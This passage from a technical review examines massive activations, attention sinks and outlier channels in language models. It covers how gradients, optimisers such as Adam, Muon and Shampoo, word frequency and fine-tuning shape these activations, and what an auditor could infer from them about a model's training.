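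The effect of V-scale alone could have another explanation, because V-scale also shortens the sink token's value vector in the forward pass. A sink is useful to a head partly because it contributes little to the output. If massive activations helped keep that contribution small, V-scale would make them unnecessary even if gradients played no role.

The backward-only control was designed to rule this out. It leaves v unchanged in the forward pass and applies V-scale's gradient rule, with C held fixed, in the backward pass. Given the same weights, the control and the standard model compute identical outputs, so any systematic difference between the trained models must come from the altered gradients. In the 0.3-billion-parameter model, the control reduced massive activations about as much as the full version did, and the first token still drew substantial attention.

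This is the strongest evidence that gradients help cause massive activations, but it leaves two gaps. First, Chen, Lin and Yao ran the control only at 0.3 billion parameters, and much larger models might behave differently. Second, the control reduces the gradient at the value vector, and gradients flow from there to both the token's hidden state and the weights that compute values. We therefore can't tell whether massive activations shrank because the hidden state received less gradient or because those weights learned differently.

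An architectural comparison described earlier also fits this account. With sandwich normalisation, the largest activation fell from 520 to 92 when the input RMSNorm applied only to queries and keys. In that design, the value gradient returns without passing through an input RMSNorm, so a large hidden state could not damp it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead conclude that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

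### Whether the gradient follows the sink

In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) studied the same chain using gated attention. They trained two versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia architecture, one with gates and one without, on 15 billion tokens. The table gives averages over layers.

| Measure at the end of training | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
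| Average attention to the first token | 0.084 | 0.013 |
| First token's value gradient, relative to the average of all other tokens | 25.4 | 5.7 |
| Largest activation | 320 | 67 |

A pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed a similar drop in the gradient ratio, from 28.2 to 4.3. This is weaker evidence than the backward-only control, because the gates reduced both the sink and the gradient, and either change could have made the massive activations smaller. Kim and colleagues limit their theoretical claim to the case where attention and incoming gradients are held fixed. In that case, a gate reduces the gradient that reaches the sink token, but they do not claim that this explains training as a whole.

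In their most useful experiment for interpreting the record, they moved the sink. They trained further models on documents separated by an end-of-text token, then inserted that token at different points in test passages. In the model without gates, a token inserted halfway through was the strongest sink 91% of the time. The token's value gradient was 29 times the average when it was inserted a quarter of the way through, 25 times at halfway, and 21 times at three quarters. The excess gradient therefore occurs at whichever token is the sink. It also shrinks when fewer tokens follow the sink, as one would expect if it is a sum over those tokens.

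The order of events is harder to establish. Li found that massive activations first appeared two layers before the attention sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. Shi and colleagues also describe massive activations as constraining the attention that follows them. These findings concern a single pass through a finished model, so they don't contradict an account of training, where gradients from a sink in a late layer can reach the weights of an early one. The two could also reinforce each other, with massive activations strengthening the sink and the sink attracting more gradient. In the Pythia models without gates, Kim and colleagues saw attention to the first token, its excess gradient and its large hidden state develop together during training. This is compatible with such a loop but doesn't show what started it.

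### A training run with fewer sinks and larger activations

An experiment on context length produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with the gradient account. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter model that differed in which positions in each text counted toward the loss. The standard version used every position from 1 to 4,096, while others used only positions with at least 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of context.

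| Positions that count towards the loss | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 (standard) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 | 10.0 |

Removing the first 1,023 positions from the loss cut the sink ratio from 46% to 13% and raised the largest activation tenfold. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, by letting a head ignore distant tokens. On the simplest version of the gradient account, the massive activation should instead have shrunk, because less gradient should gather on the first token when fewer heads attend heavily to it.

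The way the experimenters measured sinks could reconcile the two. They calculated the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens for every model, but in the models with restricted losses, none of those 64 positions had counted towards the loss. A ratio of 13% is therefore weak evidence of how much attention the first token received from positions 1,024 to 4,096, where the loss was computed. If those positions still attended strongly to the first token, plenty of gradient could have gathered on it.

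Even then, a tenfold increase needs explaining. The restricted loss covers about three quarters of the original positions. If training averages the loss over them, each position counts for a third more, and with unchanged attention the total gradient reaching the first token would stay roughly the same. The peak must then have grown because later tokens attended more to the first one, because their gradients pointed in more similar directions, or for a reason unrelated to gradients. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not measure gradients in these models, and they report the size of each peak but not its position in the text. Measuring the gradient ratio and long-range attention in the same models would test the account directly.

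The four restricted runs also don't show a simple trade-off between sinks and peaks. The run with the lowest sink ratio, 1.2%, had by far the smallest peak of the four. Each setting had only one run, and context lengths differed, so these results aren't enough to establish a trend in either direction.

A defender of the account could reply that the second theorem gives only the minimum size a hidden state needs to keep the gradient below a chosen level, and 38,470 meets that condition as well as 3,818 does. McClendon and colleagues treat this as the theory's main limitation, because a minimum doesn't explain why massive activations stop growing or later shrink. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) found that massive activations are absent when training begins, and that their ratio to the median often peaks early and then declines.

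Massive activations also have an upper limit on their size. McClendon and colleagues enlarged the sink token's hidden state in their 51-million-parameter model and continued training for 300 steps. Training removed 73% of the excess rms when they had doubled the weights behind the largest channel, and 71% when they had produced the same excess by scaling 16 channels together. Training also rebuilt the largest channel after they had zeroed it. The rebuilding is consistent with a minimum size, but the gradient account does not explain the upper limit. McClendon and colleagues trace much of the later decline to weight decay.

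Chen, Lin and Yao acknowledge that they studied only dense, Llama-like language models, and that the mechanism may not carry over to mixture-of-experts or multimodal models. They don't rule out the data, the optimiser or numerical precision as further causes. The context-length results suggest that at least one other factor has a large effect on the size of the peak. The evidence therefore supports the gradient account better as an explanation of why massive activations arise at sink tokens than of how large they become.

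### What a record of gradients would contain

The backward-only control shows that massive activations can carry information about training. The control and the standard model have the same architecture and learned from the same data, but their first-token activations differ because training handled gradients differently. An auditor could not discover this difference in training from the forward computation, and could not infer it from a small peak either, because stronger weight decay also lowers the peak.

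The optimiser also makes it harder to infer gradient sizes from a trained model. Most language models train with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its usual size, so a small but steady gradient can change a weight as much as a large one. McClendon and colleagues examined the weights that write to large channels in Pythia-410m. The raw gradients pushed to maintain those weights with a strength of about 0.0001, far below the weight decay of 0.01 that shrinks them, but after AdamW's division the push was stronger than the decay. A large channel can therefore come from weights whose gradients were small but kept pointing the same way.

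The content of the training data is even harder to recover. The gradient at the first token is a sum over all later tokens in a text, and training combines it over all the texts in a batch. A passage of computer code, a recipe and a poisoned example containing a backdoor trigger would all contribute to the same total, so the size of the resulting activation cannot show what each contributed. In a finished model, the massive activation also hardly varies with the content of the input. McClendon and colleagues found the same three largest channels at the sink token in ten unrelated passages.

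Training on particular content could still affect the total gradient on the first token by changing how strongly later tokens attend to it, or how closely their gradients align. An auditor could measure the change in attention directly instead of inferring it from the massive activation. Neither the attention nor the activation would identify the content, because many kinds of training can shift attention towards or away from the first token. If the gradient account is right, the massive activation marks a position that receives heavy attention in almost every text, whatever the model learned from those texts.

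## What pretraining settings and word frequency leave in extreme activations

Developers who release an open-weight model have to reveal its architecture so that others can run it, but they can keep the training recipe secret, including the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and number of training tokens. If the size of a massive activation depended on these settings in a regular way, an auditor could use it to estimate them.

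### How the recipe changes the peak and the sink ratio

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also varied settings like these one at a time in their 7-billion-parameter model. In their standard recipe, the learning rate climbs to 0.0003, then falls to a tenth of that, the weight decay is 0.1, and the AdamW optimiser's β2 setting is 0.95.

| Change from the standard recipe | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
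|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Learning rate of 0.000075 | 1,447 | 18.6% | 11.8 |
| Learning rate of 0.00015 | 2,251 | 31.8% | 10.7 |
| Learning rate of 0.0006 | 3,773 | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Learning rate of 0.0012 | 2,723 | 39.2% | 10.2 |
| Learning rate that never falls | 2,870 | 56.8% | 10.7 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| β2 of 0.9 | 2,832 | 49.0% | 10.1 |
| β2 of 0.999 | 1,855 | 20.9% | 10.7 |
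| Twice as many tokens | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |

Weight decay had the largest effect, and the peak more than tripled when the researchers switched it off. Under the square-root rule that McClendon and colleagues found, the peak also rises as weight decay falls, but the rule can't hold all the way down to zero, where it would give an infinite peak.

The other settings have less simple effects. β2 determines how far back AdamW's running measure of gradient size reaches, which is about 10 steps at 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999. The peak was highest at 0.95. It also rose with the learning rate up to 0.0003, levelled off and then fell, so a learning rate that is too low can produce the same peak as one that is too high.

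An auditor who measured a peak of about 1,850 in a model with this architecture could not tell from the peak alone whether an optimiser setting was poorly chosen or the training run was longer. The run with a β2 of 0.999 ended at 1,855, and the run with twice as many tokens ended at 1,848. Retraining with a different random seed would probably change the peak by more than this 0.4% difference. The sink ratios of the two runs differ clearly, at 20.9% and 63.3% respectively.

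The perplexities also differ, at 10.7 and 9.5, and the auditor can measure those without looking inside the model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the sink ratio a proxy for "optimization health", and the table largely supports them. Across nine of the ten runs, the sink ratio never rises as perplexity gets worse. The exception is the run whose learning rate never falls, which had a high sink ratio of 56.8% and a poor perplexity of 10.7. They count this setting as favourable, which is hard to reconcile with its perplexity. Apart from that run, the sink ratio adds little to a test of how well the model predicts text.

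Using the peak and the sink ratio together helps somewhat in telling training settings apart. The run without weight decay and the run with a learning rate of 0.00015 have similar sink ratios, but their peaks differ by a factor of five. However, each of these runs changed only one setting. Two real models usually differ in several, and two measurements can't determine five unknown settings.

Longer training doesn't consistently raise or lower the peak activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared two finished runs and found that doubling the tokens halved the peak. Chen, Tian and colleagues measured checkpoints from a single Ling-mini run, where the peak rose by a third between 5 and 20 trillion tokens. These are different kinds of comparison, but an auditor with only the final model would not know which pattern to expect.

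### How massive activations grow in the Pythia models

Measuring activations at several checkpoints gives a fuller picture than measuring only the final peak. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues studied all nine sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran ten texts through at least 37 of the 154 checkpoints that EleutherAI, Pythia's developer, released for each size, and divided the largest activation in each layer by the median. At the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest.

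In the first few and last few layers, the ratio typically peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. In the middle layers, it was still rising slowly when training ended at step 143,000. One formula fits both patterns:

ratio at step t = A · e^(−λx) · log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

A sets the height of the curve, λ sets how strongly it declines, and K sets the level at which it settles. γ and t₀ convert training steps into the curve's time scale. On average across all 188 layers, the fit explained about 98% of the variation (mean R² = 0.984). Such a close fit was easier to get because the researchers fitted five parameters separately to each layer's smooth curve, sometimes with only 27 points. They also don't explain why the growth takes this form.

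The curve peaks where x · log(x) = 1/λ. With made-up values of λ = 0.1, t₀ = 1 and γ = 0.0001, x is about 5.7 at the peak, which the model reaches at about step 47,000. Halving γ moves the peak to about step 95,000, so predicting the timing requires a good estimate of γ.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tried to predict the five parameters from the architecture alone, using features such as a layer's depth and the number of attention heads. On held-out examples, the best of their five statistical methods reached an R² of 0.85 for K, 0.66 for λ, 0.48 for A, 0.45 for t₀ and only 0.06 for γ. So architecture predicted the final level well but the timing hardly at all. They suggest the timing may depend on the optimisation or the order of the training data.

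The result for K may be too optimistic. The 188 examples are layers from only nine models, and neighbouring layers behave alike. If layers from the same model were in both the training and test sets, the method could have predicted a held-out layer largely from its neighbours. K is also an extrapolation in the middle layers, because the ratio had not settled by the end of training.

Independent work supports at least one of their findings, that models with fewer attention heads for their width tend to settle at higher ratios. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues divided the same total attention width into fewer, larger heads, the peak rose from 1,205 with 512 heads to 3,818 with 32, then fell slightly to 3,429 with 16.

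If the timing depends on the data or the optimiser, it would be the most useful part of the curve to an auditor, but an auditor can't see it in the finished model. A low final peak also doesn't show that activations were always small. Qiu and colleagues trained a 24-billion-parameter model with an extra learned scale for each channel, and its largest activations surged in the first tenth of training before quickly shrinking. They suggest that the large activations did the rescaling until the learned scales had grown enough to take over. In such a model, the trace of the early activations may be in the learned scales.

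### Why Adam may create outlier channels

The gradient account explains why a token's hidden state might grow long, but not why that length should be concentrated in two or three channels, since the damping depends only on the length.

The basic transformer design does not favour individual channels. Every block reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If someone rotated the residual stream and adjusted those matrices to match, the model would compute the same function with different channel values. RMSNorm's learned scales act on individual channels, but they can first be folded into the matrices that follow. In LLaMA2-7B, the two extreme values at the first token give its hidden state a length of about 2,970. A random rotation would spread that length over all 4,096 channels, with typical values around 46 and a maximum probably below 200. The token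 would no longer meet the definition of a massive activation, although the model would behave the same.

Something in training must therefore favour the channels, and the main suspect is Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives. Plain gradient descent, usually called SGD, changes the weights in proportion to the gradient g, with a learning rate η:

new w = w − η · g

Adam instead treats each weight separately. Leaving out some small corrections, weight number i changes as

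new wᵢ = wᵢ − η · mᵢ / √vᵢ

where mᵢ is a running average of that weight's gradient and vᵢ a running average of its square. If the gradient stays steady, mᵢ/√vᵢ is close to 1 or −1, whatever the gradient's size.

Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. If two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1, SGD moves them by 10η and 0.1η, while Adam moves both by about η. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the gradients become about 7.1 and 7.0. Adam again moves about η along each new axis, but in terms of the original weights, this is a step of about 1.4η for the first and zero for the second. SGD takes the same step with either set of axes. Adam can therefore treat the channels differently from other directions, though this example doesn't explain why it would make a few of them enormous.

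Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) at Anthropic arrived at this hypothesis by eliminating alternatives in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those channels had outliers. They measured how uneven the channels were using kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same hidden states.

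They first ruled out LayerNorm, the model's normalisation step, as the cause of the outliers. LayerNorm treats channels separately, but when they replaced it with a version that has a single scale for all channels, the outliers remained and were perhaps slightly stronger. Another possible cause was that computers add numbers of very different sizes imprecisely, so a model might do better to keep large values in their own channels. To test this, they rotated the trained model's weights, and the loss changed by less than it varied between random seeds.

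Elhage and colleagues then trained new models with random rotations built in. In one, every block used the same rotation between the residual stream's axes and its own. This model had no outlier channels in the residual stream but as many as usual along the axes the blocks used. In a second model, each block had its own rotation, and only small outliers remained. Both models performed about as well as the original. So the outliers come from the axes in which the blocks compute, and they become large only when the blocks share those axes. The model doesn't need the outliers to be aligned with channels. Adam was the strongest remaining candidate for their cause, but Elhage and colleagues did not train a model without it.

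In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, whose steps don't depend on the choice of axes. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the activations rose above 100. With SGD, it stayed near zero throughout training, even though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

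They call the result conclusive, which is fair for this small model. But it doesn't show how Adam produces the outliers, which they list as an open question. Kurtosis near zero also shows only that no channel stood out. A token's hidden state could still have been very long in a direction not aligned with any single channel, so the experiment doesn't test whether SGD prevents the long hidden states behind massive activations.

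### Results with Muon and Shampoo

SGD is too slow for most language models, but researchers can use newer optimisers to test the hypothesis at larger scales. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) analyses a simple model made of two multiplied matrices. In that setting, the optimisers Muon and Shampoo, which treat each weight matrix as a whole, preserve the same rotational symmetry as SGD, but Adam does not. If this symmetry were all that mattered, neither Muon nor Shampoo should produce outlier channels.

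*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimisers on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median at the input to the final output layer. Muon's models had the lowest ratios, as the hypothesis predicts, but Shampoo's had the highest, above those of AdamW. A higher learning rate raised the ratio with every optimiser.

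The Shampoo result is a serious problem for the simple version of the hypothesis, but it doesn't overturn the SGD experiment. Vlassis and colleagues used an architecture whose normalisation learns a scale for each channel, which could favour some channels under any optimiser. They also measured the last layer, where outliers may serve a different function from those in middle layers. Their learning-rate result is hard to compare with the table above too, because in the table the peak eventually fell as the learning rate rose.

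They also tested whether models with larger outliers lose more accuracy when stored at low precision, as engineers often assume. At 1.5 billion parameters, the Muon model averaged 48% accuracy when stored in 4 bits and the Shampoo model averaged 64%, though both had the same loss before this conversion. An auditor therefore can't infer how large a model's outliers are from how much accuracy it loses at low precision.

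Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the largest reduction, in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. Their model has an excess kurtosis of 0.04, against 1,818.56 in standard models, and they conclude that outliers are consequences of training strategies. But they changed the architecture as well as the optimizer. In their 1.4-billion-parameter models, replacing Adam with Muon was not enough on its own to remove the outliers.

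The optimiser also seems to matter much less once pretraining is over. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and practically tied on the other two. If outlier channels reflect the optimiser, they mainly reflect the one used in pretraining.

### Outlier dimensions and common words

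Word frequency is a property of the training data, so a trace of it in the activations would reveal something that the recipe does not. The early evidence comes from BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied channels 308 and 381 in BERT. Setting these channels' 48 normalisation parameters to zero reduced accuracy on a sentence-comparison task from 84.5% to 58.4%. The size of a token's values in these channels correlated with how often the token occurred in the pretraining data. The correlation reached about 0.5 in some layers and was much weaker for random channels.

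To test for causation, they trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. The first model's text had a separator token after every sentence, and the second's had about a tenth as many separators. In the third's, they replaced many occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. The first two models developed an outlier in channel 378, and removing it cut accuracy by 13 and 32 points. The third model's outliers were in channels 353 and 362, and removing either one cut accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

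Changing only the token frequencies changed where the outliers appeared and how much the model relied on them. But the altered text was also partly nonsense, and the third model was about three points less accurate to begin with. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the third model's lower quality could explain its weaker dependence on outliers.

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in eight newer next-word prediction models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called a channel an outlier dimension if its median size over 50,000 texts was in the top 1% of all values in the last layer. Each model had 4 to 38 of these. None were massive activations, which these models have in earlier layers.

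In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions pushed predictions towards common words. In Pythia-12B, 36 of the 5,120 channels are outlier dimensions. When the researchers set all the other channels to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens and chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 texts. Its accuracy was 4.7%, compared with less than 0.1% when they kept 36 random channels instead. When they removed only the outlier dimensions, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and the model predicted a wider range of words.

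A model scores each possible next token by multiplying every dimension of the final hidden state by a number stored for that token and adding up the results. The outlier dimensions are large in almost every text, and the numbers stored for common tokens tend to turn these large values into higher scores. In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions added about 5 to the score of "the" even in texts where the model correctly predicted "States". An extra 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 150, so the remaining dimensions must outweigh this boost for the model to predict a rarer word.

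Checkpoints of Pythia-12B show that the model learned about word frequency before most of its outlier dimensions appeared. At step 500, it had only one outlier dimension but already overpredicted words such as "the", "and" and "of". The number of outlier dimensions reached 38 between steps 3,000 and 4,000, and removing them began to affect accuracy soon afterwards. The outlier dimensions thus took over a function that the model had previously performed in another way.

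OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and Stable-12B did not show the same pattern, so a model can learn word frequencies without using outlier dimensions for them. Removing outliers made most of the newer models predict common words less often, which conflicts with the older finding that it made BERT predict them more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the kind of model and the definition of an outlier may explain this.

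An auditor could use Macocco and colleagues' method to list the tokens that a model's outlier dimensions favour. The list would probably reveal little about a model trained mostly on English, since "the" is common in nearly any English text. Macocco and colleagues also estimated word frequencies from Wikipedia, because the developers of most of the models they studied have not released the training data. To show that the outlier dimensions reflect a particular dataset, researchers would need to train the same architecture on two datasets with clearly different common words and compare the lists.

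### Tokens that training barely touched

The few tokens that don't produce massive activations in first position are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, are still close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them. For these tokens, the lack of an extreme activation reflects the training history.

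The number of exceptions barely depends on a model's size. It is 113 in Llama 2 7B and 111 in Llama 2 13B, 2,477 in Qwen2.5 7B and 2,419 in Qwen2.5 14B, and 106 in Qwen3 8B and 112 in Qwen3 14B. Qwen2.5 has more than 20 times as many exceptions as Qwen3, although both have vocabularies of about 152,000 items.

This pattern suggests that the count reflects something the models in a generation share, perhaps their training data. Qwen3's data may have covered rare scripts more fully. But the generations also differ in design, so the counts alone can't show whether training data is the cause. An auditor could check by listing the exceptions in each model and comparing those tokens' embeddings.

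For someone who has the model's weights, inspecting the embeddings is simpler than the first-position test. That test would be more useful to someone who can read activations only through a controlled interface and can submit texts without the usual start token. Finding an untrained token shows only that the token was rare in training. It doesn't show that a language was missing, because the tokenizer may split that language's words into other, more common tokens.

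### Which comparisons would support an inference

The untrained tokens have an advantage over the other traces because the auditor can compare them with thousands of other tokens in the same vocabulary, which show what normally happens in first position. The auditor therefore doesn't need a second model with a known training history.

To infer the training recipe, the auditor needs reference models with the same architecture as the suspect model and similar training data. Among the changes to optimiser settings and training length, only removing weight decay pushed the peak far above the standard value. A high peak would not prove that weight decay was removed, however, because computing the loss only on tokens with at least 1,023 others before them pushed it higher still. Comparing the suspect model with several reference runs whose weight decay is known could justify asking the developer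 about this setting. Smaller reference models would be cheaper but could mislead, since the peak's ratio to the median changes greatly with size in the Pythia results.

To identify the optimiser, an auditor would need to compare models that differ only in the optimiser. Outlier channels on their own are weak evidence for Adam, because Shampoo can also produce large extremes. Their absence could point to Muon or SGD, but also to gates or a different normalisation. The auditor would have to rule these out from the published architecture before inferring the optimiser.

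## What ordinary and harmful fine-tuning do to outlier dimensions and attention sinks

Fine-tuning is easier to audit than pretraining because developers often release the base model for comparison, while the reference models needed to study pretraining rarely exist. The base model shares the fine-tuned model's architecture and pretraining, so any difference between their extreme activations must come from the later training. The open questions are whether fine-tuning changes these activations at all and whether the change depends on what the model learned.

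### Doing a task with one channel

In 2023, Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight models that are small by current standards: BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia. They trained each model on five binary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), using four random seeds per task. They then looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer's representation of each sentence.

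GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same channels before and after fine-tuning, but their size changed greatly. The variance of the largest rose from 619 to 3,512, averaged over tasks. In Pythia-160M, the variance of the largest outlier fell from 33 to 10. The outlier channels also varied more in the Pythia models. In the two smallest, no channel was an outlier in more than 70% of the fine-tuned versions. Rudman and colleagues conclude that outliers persist regardless of task or seed, but this describes GPT-2 better than Pythia.

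To find out whether an outlier dimension held information about the task, they tried to do the task with that channel alone. They took 500 training sentences, found the channel with the highest variance and computed its mean value μ. For a new sentence with value x in that channel, the rule is

answer 1 if x > μ + ε, otherwise answer 0

They tried every ε from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, swapped the two answers if that worked better, and kept the version that scored best on the training data. The table shows the rule's accuracy on other sentences.

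| Model | SST-2, whole model | SST-2, one channel | Five tasks, whole model | Five tasks, one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.77% | 91.69% | 81.90% | 79.66% |
| Pythia-410M | 94.53% | 92.19% | 84.69% | 75.02% |
| Pythia-160M | 89.25% | 86.64% | 80.06% | 74.71% |
| ALBERT | 91.90% | 84.32% | 85.38% | 80.13% |
| Pythia-70M | 87.30% | 72.62% | 76.23% | 65.84% |
| BERT | 91.86% | 77.58% | 83.58% | 69.43% |
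| RoBERTa | 94.35% | 63.85% | 88.17% | 71.21% |
| DistilBERT | 90.14% | 54.39% | 80.48% | 63.94% |

In GPT-2, one channel out of 768 does almost as well on film reviews as the whole model. BERT's largest outlier channel scores 14 points below the whole model, but another of its channels reached 91.37%, so the information is in a channel other than the largest outlier. The Pythia-410M results are less certain than they look, because the researchers seem to have tested it on only 128 sentences per task, given that its ten scores on individual tasks are all multiples of 1/128.

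Part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose the two classes are equally common and equally spread out, and their average values in a channel differ by D. Then

variance of the channel = variance within each class + D²/4

Training a two-way classifier pushes the classes apart, so a channel that separates them well gains variance and is more likely to count as an outlier. Rudman and colleagues found that channels with higher variance usually classify better, but this doesn't mean that fine-tuning stored the task in channels that were already outliers.

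Testing the same channel before fine-tuning would help to settle this, because the channel in the original GPT-2 may already have separated positive from negative reviews to some degree. Rudman and colleagues applied the rule only to fine-tuned models. They also didn't test the channel in a GPT-2 fine-tuned on a different task, so we don't know whether the separation is specific to training on film reviews.

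Even with those controls, an auditor would have trouble using the rule. Choosing ε requires labelled examples of the task, so the auditor must already suspect what the task was. An auditor who has labelled film reviews, for example, could skip the rule and ask the model to classify them.

### What stays the same in larger models

Massive activations in larger models seem to be more stable than the outlier dimensions of these small classifiers. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B, and found the values and positions of the massive activations largely unchanged. The exception was Mixtral-8x7B, where the massive activations at the newline token disappeared after fine-tuning. They compared plots of a few example texts, so they would have missed small shifts.

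The channels stay the same even when a model is trained on a new kind of input. LLaVA-1.5-7B is a LLaMA-based model trained further to answer questions about images. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that its massive activations are in channels 1415 and 2533, the same two as in LLaMA2-7B. Some image tokens also become sinks, and their massive activations are in those channels too.

Attention sinks also persist. Gu and colleagues call the effect of instruction tuning on them insignificant, although the sink ratio in Mistral-7B fell by nine points.

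One possible reason is that useful fine-tuning mostly doesn't change the weights that produce extreme activations. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) studied "super weights", individual weights that produce massive activations. In the open model OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts they tried. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which learns small adjustments to chosen weight matrices, and the average size of the super weights changed by only 0.03%. This is weak evidence that super weights persist through fine-tuning, because LoRA adjusted only the attention matrices and most super weights are in the feed-forward blocks.

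In another, more informative experiment, they trained only the model's 4,096 largest weights and froze the rest. Accuracy on science questions fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 random weights in the feed-forward output matrices, accuracy rose to 64%. They ran this control with a single seed, and size is an imperfect way to find super weights, because in five newer models zeroing the two largest weights did no harm. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning concentrated on the largest weights damages a model, while small changes elsewhere can teach it a task.

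### When activations look unchanged but the content differs

An overall comparison of hidden states can also make it seem that fine-tuning changes very little. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, one each for logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. For each copy, Chopra measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after this training, averaged over tokens in held-out examples.

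Chopra made the same comparison with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder was trained on the model's hidden states before this extra training and stayed fixed. The table shows the final similarities at layer 22 of 26, where they were lowest in almost every case.

| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Similarity of hidden states | Similarity of autoencoder features |
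|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A hidden state can change substantially and still have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with its original value. If two vectors have the same length and a similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. Large channels can also hide changes in the rest of the vector. If a few unchanged channels accounted for 96% of a hidden state's squared length, the similarity would still be 0.96 even if the values in all the other channels became completely unrelated to what they were.

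Chopra did not measure the extreme channels separately, so it isn't clear how much they contribute to the high similarities. The low feature similarities don't necessarily mean that the hidden states changed much, because a sparse autoencoder switches features on and off at thresholds, and a small shift in the hidden state can change which features are active. Chopra also did not compare two copies trained on the same task with different seeds, which would have shown how much of the change reflects the task.

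Whether a comparison reveals fine-tuning can also depend on the input text. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their activations have a similar structure on web text but differ in the late layers on instructions. An auditor who compared the models only on web text could miss this difference, although narrow fine-tuning can leave a detectable activation difference even on unrelated text.

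### Whether large channels detect particular subjects

*Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) argues that extreme channels arise because the model specialises, and that individual channels act as detectors for subjects such as biology or mathematics. This conflicts with the view that massive activations are a by-product of architecture and barely vary with the input, in which case they should have nothing to do with subject matter.

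Their criterion needs no training. They run 50 questions on a subject through the model and score each channel j as

s(j) = average over layers and questions of |average of channel j over the question's tokens|

The 100 channels with the highest scores are the subject's "domain-critical dimensions". To test whether these channels matter, the researchers set each of the model's channels to zero in turn, in every layer, and measured accuracy on 50 other questions for each of 57 subjects. In Gemma-2-2b, which has 2,304 channels, the top 100 by size included on average 89% of the ten channels whose removal did the most harm. A random choice of 100 would include about 4%. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the single most harmful channel for each subject cut average accuracy from 73% to 22%.

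These results show that large channels matter, but not that they are specific to a subject. To test whether they are, Roh and colleagues compared zeroing a channel from the subject's own ranking with zeroing the channel of the same rank for another subject chosen at random.

| Rank of the zeroed channel | Accuracy lost, own subject | Accuracy lost, random other subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.23 points | 1.86 points |
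| 5 | 3.37 points | 1.89 points |
| 10 | 3.37 points | 1.75 points |
| 15 | 1.16 points | 0.74 points |
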